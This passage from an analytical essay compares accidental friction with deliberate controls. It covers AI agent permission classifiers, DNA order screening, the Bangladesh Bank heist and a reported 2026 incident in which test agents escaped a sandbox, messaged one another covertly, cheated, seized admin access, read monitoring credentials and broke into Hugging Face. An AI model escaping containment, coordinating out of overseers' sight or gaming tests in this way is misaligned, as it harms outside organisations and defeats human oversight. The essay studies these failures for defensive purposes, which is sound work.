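Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't interrupt them. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not destroy anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic's figures from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.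 But users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The gap in the experiment is so large that the ordering is unlikely to be wrong, even if the exact figures are.

The incentive model explains why users gave up a control that protected their own work. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause $1,000 of damage, so the expected damage is 10 cents per request. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests prevents 1.4 cents of damage per request. If an hour of work is worth $60, reading each request for five seconds costs 8.3 cents, so even a user who bears the whole loss should switch the prompts off. A classifier that catches 89% prevents 8.9 cents of damage and takes a fraction of a second. These numbers are invented, but they show that a control can fail commercially because it prevents too little damage, whoever bears the loss.

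Anthropic introduced the classifier as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. The classifier should never allow some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. OpenAI's competing product, Codex, also has an automated review mode.

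The change replaced a slow, unreliable check with a faster and better one, but it also removed a pause. While the agent waited for an answer, it did nothing, and somebody was at the keyboard. Anthropic advertises that agents can now run for hours without interruption, so when the classifier misses something, the agent may do much more before anyone looks. In an exercise by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, the classifier still missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. A sensible compromise would be to ask for approval rarely and only for such changes, since people evidently do read requests that look like decisions.

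### Firms that block agents

Commercial pressure also creates friction. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon complained that the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its ads, which an agent ignores. Both motives are plausible, and Amazon was developing its own shopping agents. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have forbidden agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission.

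Such barriers can slow a harmful agent as well as a useful one. If a site requires a person to confirm each order, an agent can't place five hundred orders in a minute. The firm also has a strong reason to maintain the barrier and repair it when somebody gets around it, because the firm bears the whole loss of advertising revenue. By the tests described earlier, this friction looks much more like a deliberate control than like a clerk's slow typing.

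A block meant to protect a retailer's revenue has a different purpose, however, and is likely to end differently. The retailer will admit agents when they bring in enough sales or when their makers pay for access. It could do so in a single contract, even if agents remain just as dangerous. eBay's exception for agents with permission already allows this.

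## Is the screening of synthetic DNA orders getting tighter?

Governments fine banks that pay sanctioned people, and the threat of fines has kept sanctions screening in place. Companies that make synthetic DNA have also screened their orders for about twenty years, but mostly without a law requiring it. A laboratory that needs a gene uploads the sequence to a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Nearly all customers want the DNA for ordinary research, but someone trying to make a dangerous virus or toxin could use the same service. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes these companies as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

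*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of synthetic DNA orders to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, showing that a genetic sequence could be enough to make a virus. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government and companies have since added to the screening in a series of reactive steps.

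### From order to delivery

Screening starts when a customer submits a DNA sequence. Software compares it with sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. If the software flags the order, an expert examines the match, finds out what the customer wants the DNA for, and decides whether the company should fill, refuse or report the order.

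Comparing DNA sequences is harder than matching words because living things share much of their DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American standard that applied until October 2026 had software check each stretch of 200 letters. The software flagged a stretch if its closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism contained the identical stretch. Without that exception, it would have flagged many genes that dangerous microbes share with harmless ones.

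Software screens orders quickly, but expert review is slow. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that companies can automate most of the process, but that anything close to a match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and is costly to run. Few companies publish actual times or costs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the software flags one order in 50, and each flagged order takes an hour of an expert's time, at $100 an hour. The review then costs an average of $2 per order. A customer whose order is flagged may wait two days if the expert has other files to read.

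Orders spend most of those two days waiting for review, as they did with the chemical supplier's compliance officer, and the company would gladly eliminate the wait. The delay also mostly affects honest customers whose orders looked suspicious. A dangerous order that the software misses goes into production without delay. So screening protects people by refusing orders and alerting somebody, and it would protect them just as well if the review took ten minutes.

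An earlier alert gives investigators more time to respond. Suppose the software flags an order on day 1 and the expert reaches a decision on day 4. If the company tells the police only after the decision, investigators lose three days. Under a new American policy, the screening service will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. They will then learn of suspicious orders sooner, provided that somebody reads the reports. If American companies took 100,000 orders a month and flagged one in 50, the authorities would receive 2,000 reports a month, nearly all about legitimate research.

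### American rules since 2024

US law restricts who may possess or export certain pathogens and toxins, but no federal law requires DNA companies to check what their customers order. The Department of Health and Human Services has instead issued voluntary guidance. The latest version, announced in the Federal Register (2023), encourages good practice in checking orders and customers and in keeping records.

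In April 2024 the White House went further with a framework that would require anyone who received federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* reports that the first parts were due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

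Nine days after that date, on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that the order created uncertainty about the existing framework instead of strengthening oversight. The administration still supported screening. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to use companies that screen, and for enforcement that did not rely on the companies' assurances. But no replacement had appeared by the end of August 2025, and in September 2026 the government's web page still promised an update.

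Meanwhile, the old framework's timetable still called for a stricter standard from 13 October 2026. Software would examine stretches of 50 letters instead of 200, and companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. In *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, Eurofins Genomics told customers to expect tougher screening of short strands from that month. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram reported that the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying the standard.

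The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run disguised tests of the suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the old framework.

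The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. After a violation, a researcher's institution can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and a single researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control where their laboratories buy synthetic DNA. This regulates sellers indirectly, and only those that want these customers.

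The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on one in *Science*, quotes several biosecurity experts who welcome the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy gives NIST the job of maintaining the control but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding", so NIST has no assured budget for the work.

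A later president could also revise the policy. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that companies would be slow to invest in screening if each administration changed the rules, and asked Congress to put the rules into law. The 15-month wait partly supports this, because a supplier that spent money in 2024 to meet the framework couldn't know in 2026 whether it still applied.

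Two bills in Congress would do what ARI wanted. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all DNA providers screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would cover every company selling to customers in the United States and subject them to audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House bill is H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by November 2026, and both lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Writers at NTI are already aiming for the next Congress.

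### Other countries

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require companies selling in the EU to screen orders. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also lists New Zealand among the places working on screening.

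China tightened its biosecurity rules in November 2026, but the revised rules wouldn't require a Chinese company to check an order for part of a virus. They cover the collection, use and export of human tissue, cells and genetic data, according to the Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. Their purpose is to keep Chinese samples and data out of foreign hands.

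| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Health department guidance, 2023 | Voluntary |
| United States | Framework of April 2024 | Condition of federal funding, in doubt from May 2025, replaced in November 2026 |
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026 | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills of 2026 | Not enacted |
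| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposal |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| China | Rules on human genetic resources, November 2026 | Binding, but not about DNA orders |

Hopkins expects American rules to spread abroad through trade. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to screen their orders, and it may find it simpler to screen everybody's. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small company that sells only at home would have no such reason to screen.

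### How well does screening work?

In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome and received it by post, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts. Few companies screened orders at the time. That year, an official advisory board recommended that the US government issue screening guidelines, according to a report from the genomics institute JCVI.

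Screening was already common by 2024, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Kevin Esvelt, ran a larger test. They placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. The providers broke no law, and the pieces are far from a working virus. But if screening is meant to make companies question such orders, it failed at nearly all of these providers.

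The test gives some evidence of how companies screened orders in 2023 and 2024, but the software has changed since then. The best-documented update followed a study that Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to redesign known dangerous proteins. The new versions had unfamiliar sequences, but computer models predicted that some would keep the original function. Because screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, it missed some of these designs in computer tests. Before the update, results varied considerably between programs.

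The researchers told the makers of the software before they told the public. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the makers shipped fixes before the paper appeared. After the update, the programs caught on average about 97% of the designs that the models rated most likely to work, but about 3% still got through. Nobody produced the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the designs would have been dangerous.

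The screening adapted when somebody found a way round it, as a maintained control should. But the fix depended on friendly researchers finding the gap first, and it protects only the companies that install it. The same applies to a tool from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which assesses an order as a whole, while older software checks each piece separately. On test data chosen by its developers, the tool caught every disguised order and raised no false alarms, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. The result is promising, but real orders are messier than the test data.

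Current screening can be measured against the goals in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote for Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. By 2030, they want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want outsiders to remain unsure which providers might let an order through. This matters because, if 20 of 100 providers don't screen, a buyer who knows which ones can avoid being refused, while a buyer who has to guess has an 80% chance of starting with a company that screens and may be reported to the police.

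That last goal is hard to combine with certification. Universities need to know which suppliers the government has certified, but anyone who sees a list of those suppliers can work out which others are not certified.

### Cheaper DNA and machines on the bench

Gronvall pointed out in 2019 that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. In the invented example above, screening costs $2 per order. That is 1% of a $200 order, which a company would hardly notice. If the price falls to $20, the same $2 is 10%, which might be the whole profit. A rival that doesn't screen can charge $18 and earn as much.

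Gammack describes this pressure from inside the industry. Many providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group with a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary and he calls the arrangement largely an honour system. Providers that skip screening may win the order, and he expects somebody to decide eventually that the money matters more than screening. A DNA company would suffer almost none of the harm from an epidemic, so on the incentive model it's surprising that so many companies screen. Concern for their reputation and a wish to avoid rules stricter than a guideline probably explain part of it.

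The other pressure comes from benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. DNA Script, a manufacturer, says its machine produces short strands within a few hours, and has signed distributors in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. It advertises the machine as a way to avoid long delivery times. Those delays are an incidental friction, and researchers are right to welcome their removal. But when customers ordered DNA from an outside company, somebody also checked the sequence. A benchtop machine removes that check along with the wait unless its maker builds in a check.

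The November 2026 policy tries to make manufacturers do that. A machine bought with federal research money must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, and may work offline only under limited conditions. In principle this is a stronger control than a company's review, because the machine cannot run an unauthorised job, just as Surden's car cannot break the speed limit. However, the machine's lock has to withstand tampering by an owner who has the machine to themselves, while a check at a distant company does not.

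Gronvall notes that the rule applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. She and Esvelt also see gaps in the policy's coverage. It doesn't apply to buyers without federal money, and people can obtain a dangerous pathogen without ordering DNA. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparations, which speed up the response to an epidemic whatever its origin.

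### The case for and against a mandate

The DNA synthesis industry has asked to be regulated, which is unusual for an industry. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

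The manufacturers already pay for screening, so a law that makes their rivals pay too would cost them little and remove the rivals' advantage. This gives them a selfish reason to support one, but it matches the public interest and gives the control a lobby that most safety rules lack. Gammack wants a national law because he fears that a patchwork of state rules would be awkward to follow and easy to avoid. California is considering its own bill, AB 1864.

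Opponents have mostly worried about speed. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes, and favored voluntary guidelines encouraged by the government. Recent events partly support this objection. The makers of screening software fixed the gap that Wittmann and colleagues found before most people had heard of it, while the government took 18 months over a revision due in three months and did not explain a new standard before it fell due. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. For example, a requirement that costs $500,000 a year to meet would burden a large company much less than a new one.

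The objection is strongest against a law that fixes technical details, such as the length of DNA to check or a list of sequences. It is much weaker against a law that requires every provider to screen orders and pass regular tests but leaves the details to an agency. NTI suggests something like this, with binding rules from the Commerce Department, a review every two years and testing by NIST. Voluntary guidelines can keep up with the technology, but an attacker needs only one company that declines to follow them.

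### Cloud labs

Cloud labs, which run experiments remotely for customers, could also check those customers. The Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 work with automated equipment. The project tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. In theory, a cloud lab could screen better than a DNA company does, because it receives instructions for the whole experiment and can check whether they make sense for the customer's stated purpose.

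None of the American measures described above requires it to ask. The November 2026 policy governs the purchase of DNA and synthesizers with federal research money. If a cloud lab orders DNA on a customer's behalf, the supplier may check the sequence and the lab without ever learning who the customer is. The health department's guidance recommends that companies verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records when it is resold or transferred (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*). But this recommendation is voluntary, and it doesn't apply to an experiment that involves no such sequence.

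In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule that does name cloud labs. It would limit American investment in certain foreign technologies, including "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure", according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The rule would affect who can finance such a lab abroad, but it would not require any lab to check its customers. Cotton's bill might eventually lead to a rule that does, because it calls for a survey of the government's biosecurity powers and a plan to fill the gaps. For now, each cloud lab decides for itself whom to serve and what to ask them.

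## What slowed or stopped real attacks by people and by AI agents?

In February 2016 thieves tried to steal $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and succeeded in stealing about $81 million. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators and lawyers have reconstructed much of both attacks to the minute, so we can see when each friction delayed the attackers and whether anybody used the time.

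### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Most of what we know about the theft comes from two accounts. Das and Spicer investigated it for Reuters, interviewing officials in several countries and reading payment messages and internal documents. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a lawsuit in New York, gives exact times but presents only the bank's side. In it, the bank accuses staff of the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a large Philippine bank, of helping to launder the money. A federal judge dismissed the racketeering claim (Schofield, 2020). A New York state court later declined to dismiss a suit against RCBC, which denies the allegations and appealed, according to The Daily Star's *Philippine bank at centre of cyber heist appeals New York court loss*.

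According to the complaint, the thieves spent almost a year moving quietly through Bangladesh Bank's network. Somebody opened four accounts under false names at an RCBC branch in Manila in May 2015 and left them unused for nearly nine months. Nobody raised an alarm during these preparations, so their slowness did not help the defenders respond.

The theft itself began on Thursday 4 February at 8:55 p.m. in Dhaka (9:55 a.m. in New York), after most staff had left for the Friday-Saturday weekend. The Fed rejected nearly all of the first payment orders because they didn't name an intermediary bank. (There were 36 orders, one of them complete, according to the complaint, and 35, all incomplete, according to Das and Spicer.) The thieves added the missing names and tried again. Between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m. the Fed paid four orders, worth $81 million, to the accounts in Manila. It also paid $20 million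 to an account in Sri Lanka.

iTnews' *NY Fed rejected cyber-heist transfer before moving $111m* points out that the Fed had turned down the same four Manila orders a few hours earlier. The formatting rule was an incidental friction, since its purpose was to route payments correctly. It cost the thieves up to two and a half hours, but nobody took the faulty orders as a sign of fraud.

The orders also differed from those Bangladesh Bank normally sent. Over the previous eight months it had issued 285 payment orders, about 36 a month, and none had gone to an individual, according to Das and Spicer's source. The thieves sent a month's worth in a few hours, mostly to individuals. But the Fed generally checked for unusual patterns only the day after a payment. It had focused its security resources on money laundering and sanctions instead, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh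 heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*.

A rule requiring Dhaka to confirm any payment to an individual before its release would have stopped all four Manila payments without delaying any of the 285 genuine ones. A fixed 24-hour hold might have been too short, because staff in Dhaka didn't discover the theft until 36 hours after the last payment.

### A street called Jupiter

Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Heist* (2016) reports that 30 of the resubmitted orders, worth about $850 million, were held for a sanctions review. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran, neither of which was connected to the theft. Das and Spicer report that the match led the Fed to examine the orders more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders called it a "total fluke"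 that the Fed did not pay the full $951 million.

The match did not stop the four Manila payments, which also contained the word and went through automatically. Months later, the congresswoman Carolyn Maloney was still asking the Fed why it had paid five orders and not the others. Staff had also questioned 12 orders on Thursday evening, partly because they paid individuals, so the Fed might have stopped some of them without the match.

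The screening was a deliberate control, but it worked here by accident. A more precise program that could tell a street from a tanker would have found no match, and banks want such programs because they reduce false hits. The control's imprecision probably saved most of the money, and nobody was trying to keep the control imprecise.

Luck also played a part in Sri Lanka, where the thieves had misspelt the recipient's name as "Shalika Fundation". Staff at the receiving bank, who were checking for suspicious payments, noticed the mistake and the unusually large amount, and the bank returned the $20 million.

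### The long weekend

The three banks that had to cooperate were closed on different days. The bank in Dhaka was closed on Friday and Saturday, the one in New York on Saturday and Sunday, and the one in Manila from Saturday to Monday because of the Lunar New Year. The first day after Thursday's payments when all three were open was Tuesday 9 February. According to the complaint, the thieves chose the date to exploit these closures.

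The New York Fed sent its first query at nearly 4 a.m. on Friday, Dhaka time. The thieves had disabled the printer that normally printed such messages, and the official on duty assumed it was an ordinary fault because the printer had failed before. Staff couldn't print the messages until about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday. They then emailed, phoned and faxed the Fed, but they used contact details from its website that the Fed monitored only on weekdays.

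RCBC staff became suspicious on Friday evening and put a hold on the four accounts. According to the complaint, a senior executive had the hold lifted about 45 minutes later, after the branch manager vouched for the customers. About $58 million of the $81 million was still in the accounts, and it stayed there all weekend because the bank was closed. It began to move again at 10:24 a.m. on Tuesday, almost 68 hours after staff in Dhaka discovered the theft.

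The defenders had those 68 hours to respond because a bank was closed, but they lost nearly all of that time to office closures. Dhaka asked RCBC to freeze the accounts on Monday afternoon, but RCBC had disconnected from the messaging system on Sunday. The complaint suggests that somebody did this on purpose. RCBC read the request at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday, 73 minutes before the withdrawals resumed, but did not freeze the accounts until 3:31 p.m., when they held about $68,000. Bangladesh had recovered only about $18 million by August, according to Fortune (2016).

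| What happened | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York rejected badly formatted orders | Incidental friction | Delayed the thieves by up to two and a half hours, before anyone suspected them |
| "Jupiter" matched a sanctions list | Deliberate control, working by luck | Helped to stop 30 orders worth about $850 million |
| Staff in Sri Lanka questioned a payment | Deliberate control, helped by a spelling mistake | Saved $20 million |
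| RCBC put a hold on the accounts | Deliberate control | Held about $58 million for 45 minutes |
| Dhaka and New York closed for the weekend | Incidental friction | Delayed the discovery and the warnings |
| RCBC closed until Tuesday | Incidental friction | Kept about $58 million in place, but also delayed the freeze |

RCBC would have protected over 70% of the money that reached the Philippines if it had kept its Friday hold in place. The hold did not depend on luck or the weekend, and RCBC placed it a day before anyone in Dhaka knew about the theft.

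The defenders could also have shortened r, the time they needed to stop the harm, at very little cost. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, according to Das and Spicer's source. With such a line in 2016, Bangladesh Bank could have reached the New York Fed on Saturday, though the Fed would still have needed someone at the Philippine bank to answer.

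### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find them.

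OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server meant only to supply software. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using these messages and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

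The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, found the intrusion, took the server offline and fixed the flaws it knew about. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July (times for this incident are in UTC).

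OpenAI had therefore received an alert two weeks before the attack. That was enough time to respond, since on 19 July responders began stopping the tests less than six hours after a new alert. Ending the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents used a different flaw in July. But suspending all such tests until OpenAI understood the messages would probably have prevented it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

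The alert may have been easy to dismiss because it came from a hacking test, where everyone expects behaviour that looks like hacking. RCBC's executive and the official with the broken printer also had innocent explanations for what they saw. The trainers at Sandia would not have counted any of these as a detection, because nobody who noticed the signals judged them correctly.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

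The agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first commands on its servers that afternoon, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. Their last recorded action came on Monday at 2:14 p.m., after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

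Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. If so, the company noticed something on the Saturday, but the agents needed only half a day to gain wide control. noze reports that several security tools had produced signals, but the system did not rate them as serious enough. Hugging Face had to pick them out from thousands of minor events while the agents kept trying new routes, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

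The weekend may have helped the agents, though there is no sign that they chose it as the thieves in 2016 apparently did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A deliberate control also slowed the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which let it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. Hugging Face was still able to reconstruct what the agents had done, but a company with no alternative model ready could lose much more time.

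Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July at 12:03 p.m., OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. Responders began to stop the tests at 5:37 p.m. Between those times, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face's login details among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

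### Other incidents in 2026

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

| Incident | Start | Alarm | Containment | Public disclosure | What ended it |
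|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a server at OpenAI | 26 June | 27 June, but OpenAI let the test continue | 5 July | Details on 26 August | The server failed, and staff took it offline |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | About 11 July at Hugging Face | 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face cut off network access |
| Agents go further into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | From 19 July | Details on 26 August | OpenAI stopped the tests and removed the agents' access |
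| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | – |

It was luck that the server in the first row failed when agents misused it. Its failure prompted the investigation that the alert of 27 June had not. A sturdier server would have let the agents carry on for longer. OpenAI's containment lasted only two days, because the agents found another way out once the tests resumed.

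In the later rows, people ended the incidents by cutting off access or stopping the tests. Both actions are quick once somebody with the authority decides to act. An agent depends on computers that somebody else can switch off if they know which ones. Hugging Face could cut the agents' access to its own network, but it couldn't shut them down because it didn't know they were running at OpenAI.

### Where the time went

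The timelines show roughly how much time people lost before and after the first alarm. For Bangladesh, the table below runs from the last fraudulent payment to the first withdrawal on Tuesday. For Hugging Face, it ends when the agents first obtained confidential information. Neither endpoint is exactly T, the moment when harm becomes irreversible, because much of the stolen money stayed in other RCBC accounts for a while after Tuesday, and the agents did limited damage after they got in.

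| Period | Total | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh theft, counting Dhaka's discovery as the alarm | 104 hours | 35% | 65% |
| Bangladesh theft, counting the first warning by RCBC's staff | 104 hours | 15% | 85% |
| From the takeover of OpenAI's server to the attack on Hugging Face | 14 days | At most 8% | At least 92% |
| From the agents' return to the internet to the attack on Hugging Face | 77 hours | 100% | None |

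The last row is consistent with the common worry that attacks are detected late. The agents spent three days on the internet looking for a way into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's next alert came eight days after the agents had found one.

In the other rows, most of the time passed after somebody had noticed something wrong, while people misread the warning, overruled it or failed to reach the right office. An earlier alarm would have helped little unless it had also been harder to explain away. If an alarm counts as detection only once somebody with the authority to act judges it genuine, detection was late in all four rows, but a faster sensor would not have prevented the delay.

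Different things delayed the two attacks. In 2016 a closed bank, an incidental friction, kept about $58 million in place for three days, which was long enough for a competent response. Instant payments at all hours would remove that pause. In 2026 the agents had to wait for very little because they didn't need cash, a courier or an open bank. The sandbox, a deliberate control, delayed them, but most of that delay came before any alarm that somebody acted on.

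The agents' narrow goal, rather than friction, limited the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) concluded that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They took data from five datasets containing test answers, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and data it publishes for users. With the access they had by Sunday, the agents could probably have done much more damage if their goal had required it. Like the American towns that had near-Bhopals, Hugging Face was lucky that one of the conditions for a disaster was missing.

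OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, since those safeguards were off during the test. But OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and it is easier to recognise an attack in old records than while it is happening.

### Attacks that never become cases

Outsiders have examined only part of what OpenAI's agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, the AI evaluation group. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the messages to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at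 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the alert of 27 June and the response of 19 July, so the account of both comes from OpenAI.

One bank theft and a few months of agent incidents are also a small sample. Everything happened on computers, with no need to wait for a chemical to dry or a cell culture to grow, so we can't use these cases to estimate how long physical limits would delay a harmful project. The agent incidents also took place during tests, some of them with safeguards deliberately removed. The same models might have failed less often in ordinary use, or people might have taken an alert more seriously if they couldn't attribute it to a test.

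The sample probably makes deliberate controls look worse than they are. Suppose agents try to leave their sandboxes 1,000 times, and the controls stop 990 attempts within seconds. Nobody writes a technical report about those 990. If four of the remaining ten cause enough trouble to become public, readers see four failures and no successes, although the controls worked 99% of the time. The bias can also go the other way, because companies don't report attacks they never notice.

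Better records would reduce both errors. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. In August METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. If more companies published such results and the number of attempts their controls had stopped, researchers could estimate how often a control works.

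## Which kind of friction does the argument for long response windows rely on?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent three days on the internet before they got in, and then needed about half a day to gain wide control of its systems. In a 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Both timescales can be right, because the essay is mainly about how quickly people put AI to use, whereas the attack is an example of how quickly an AI system can do harm.

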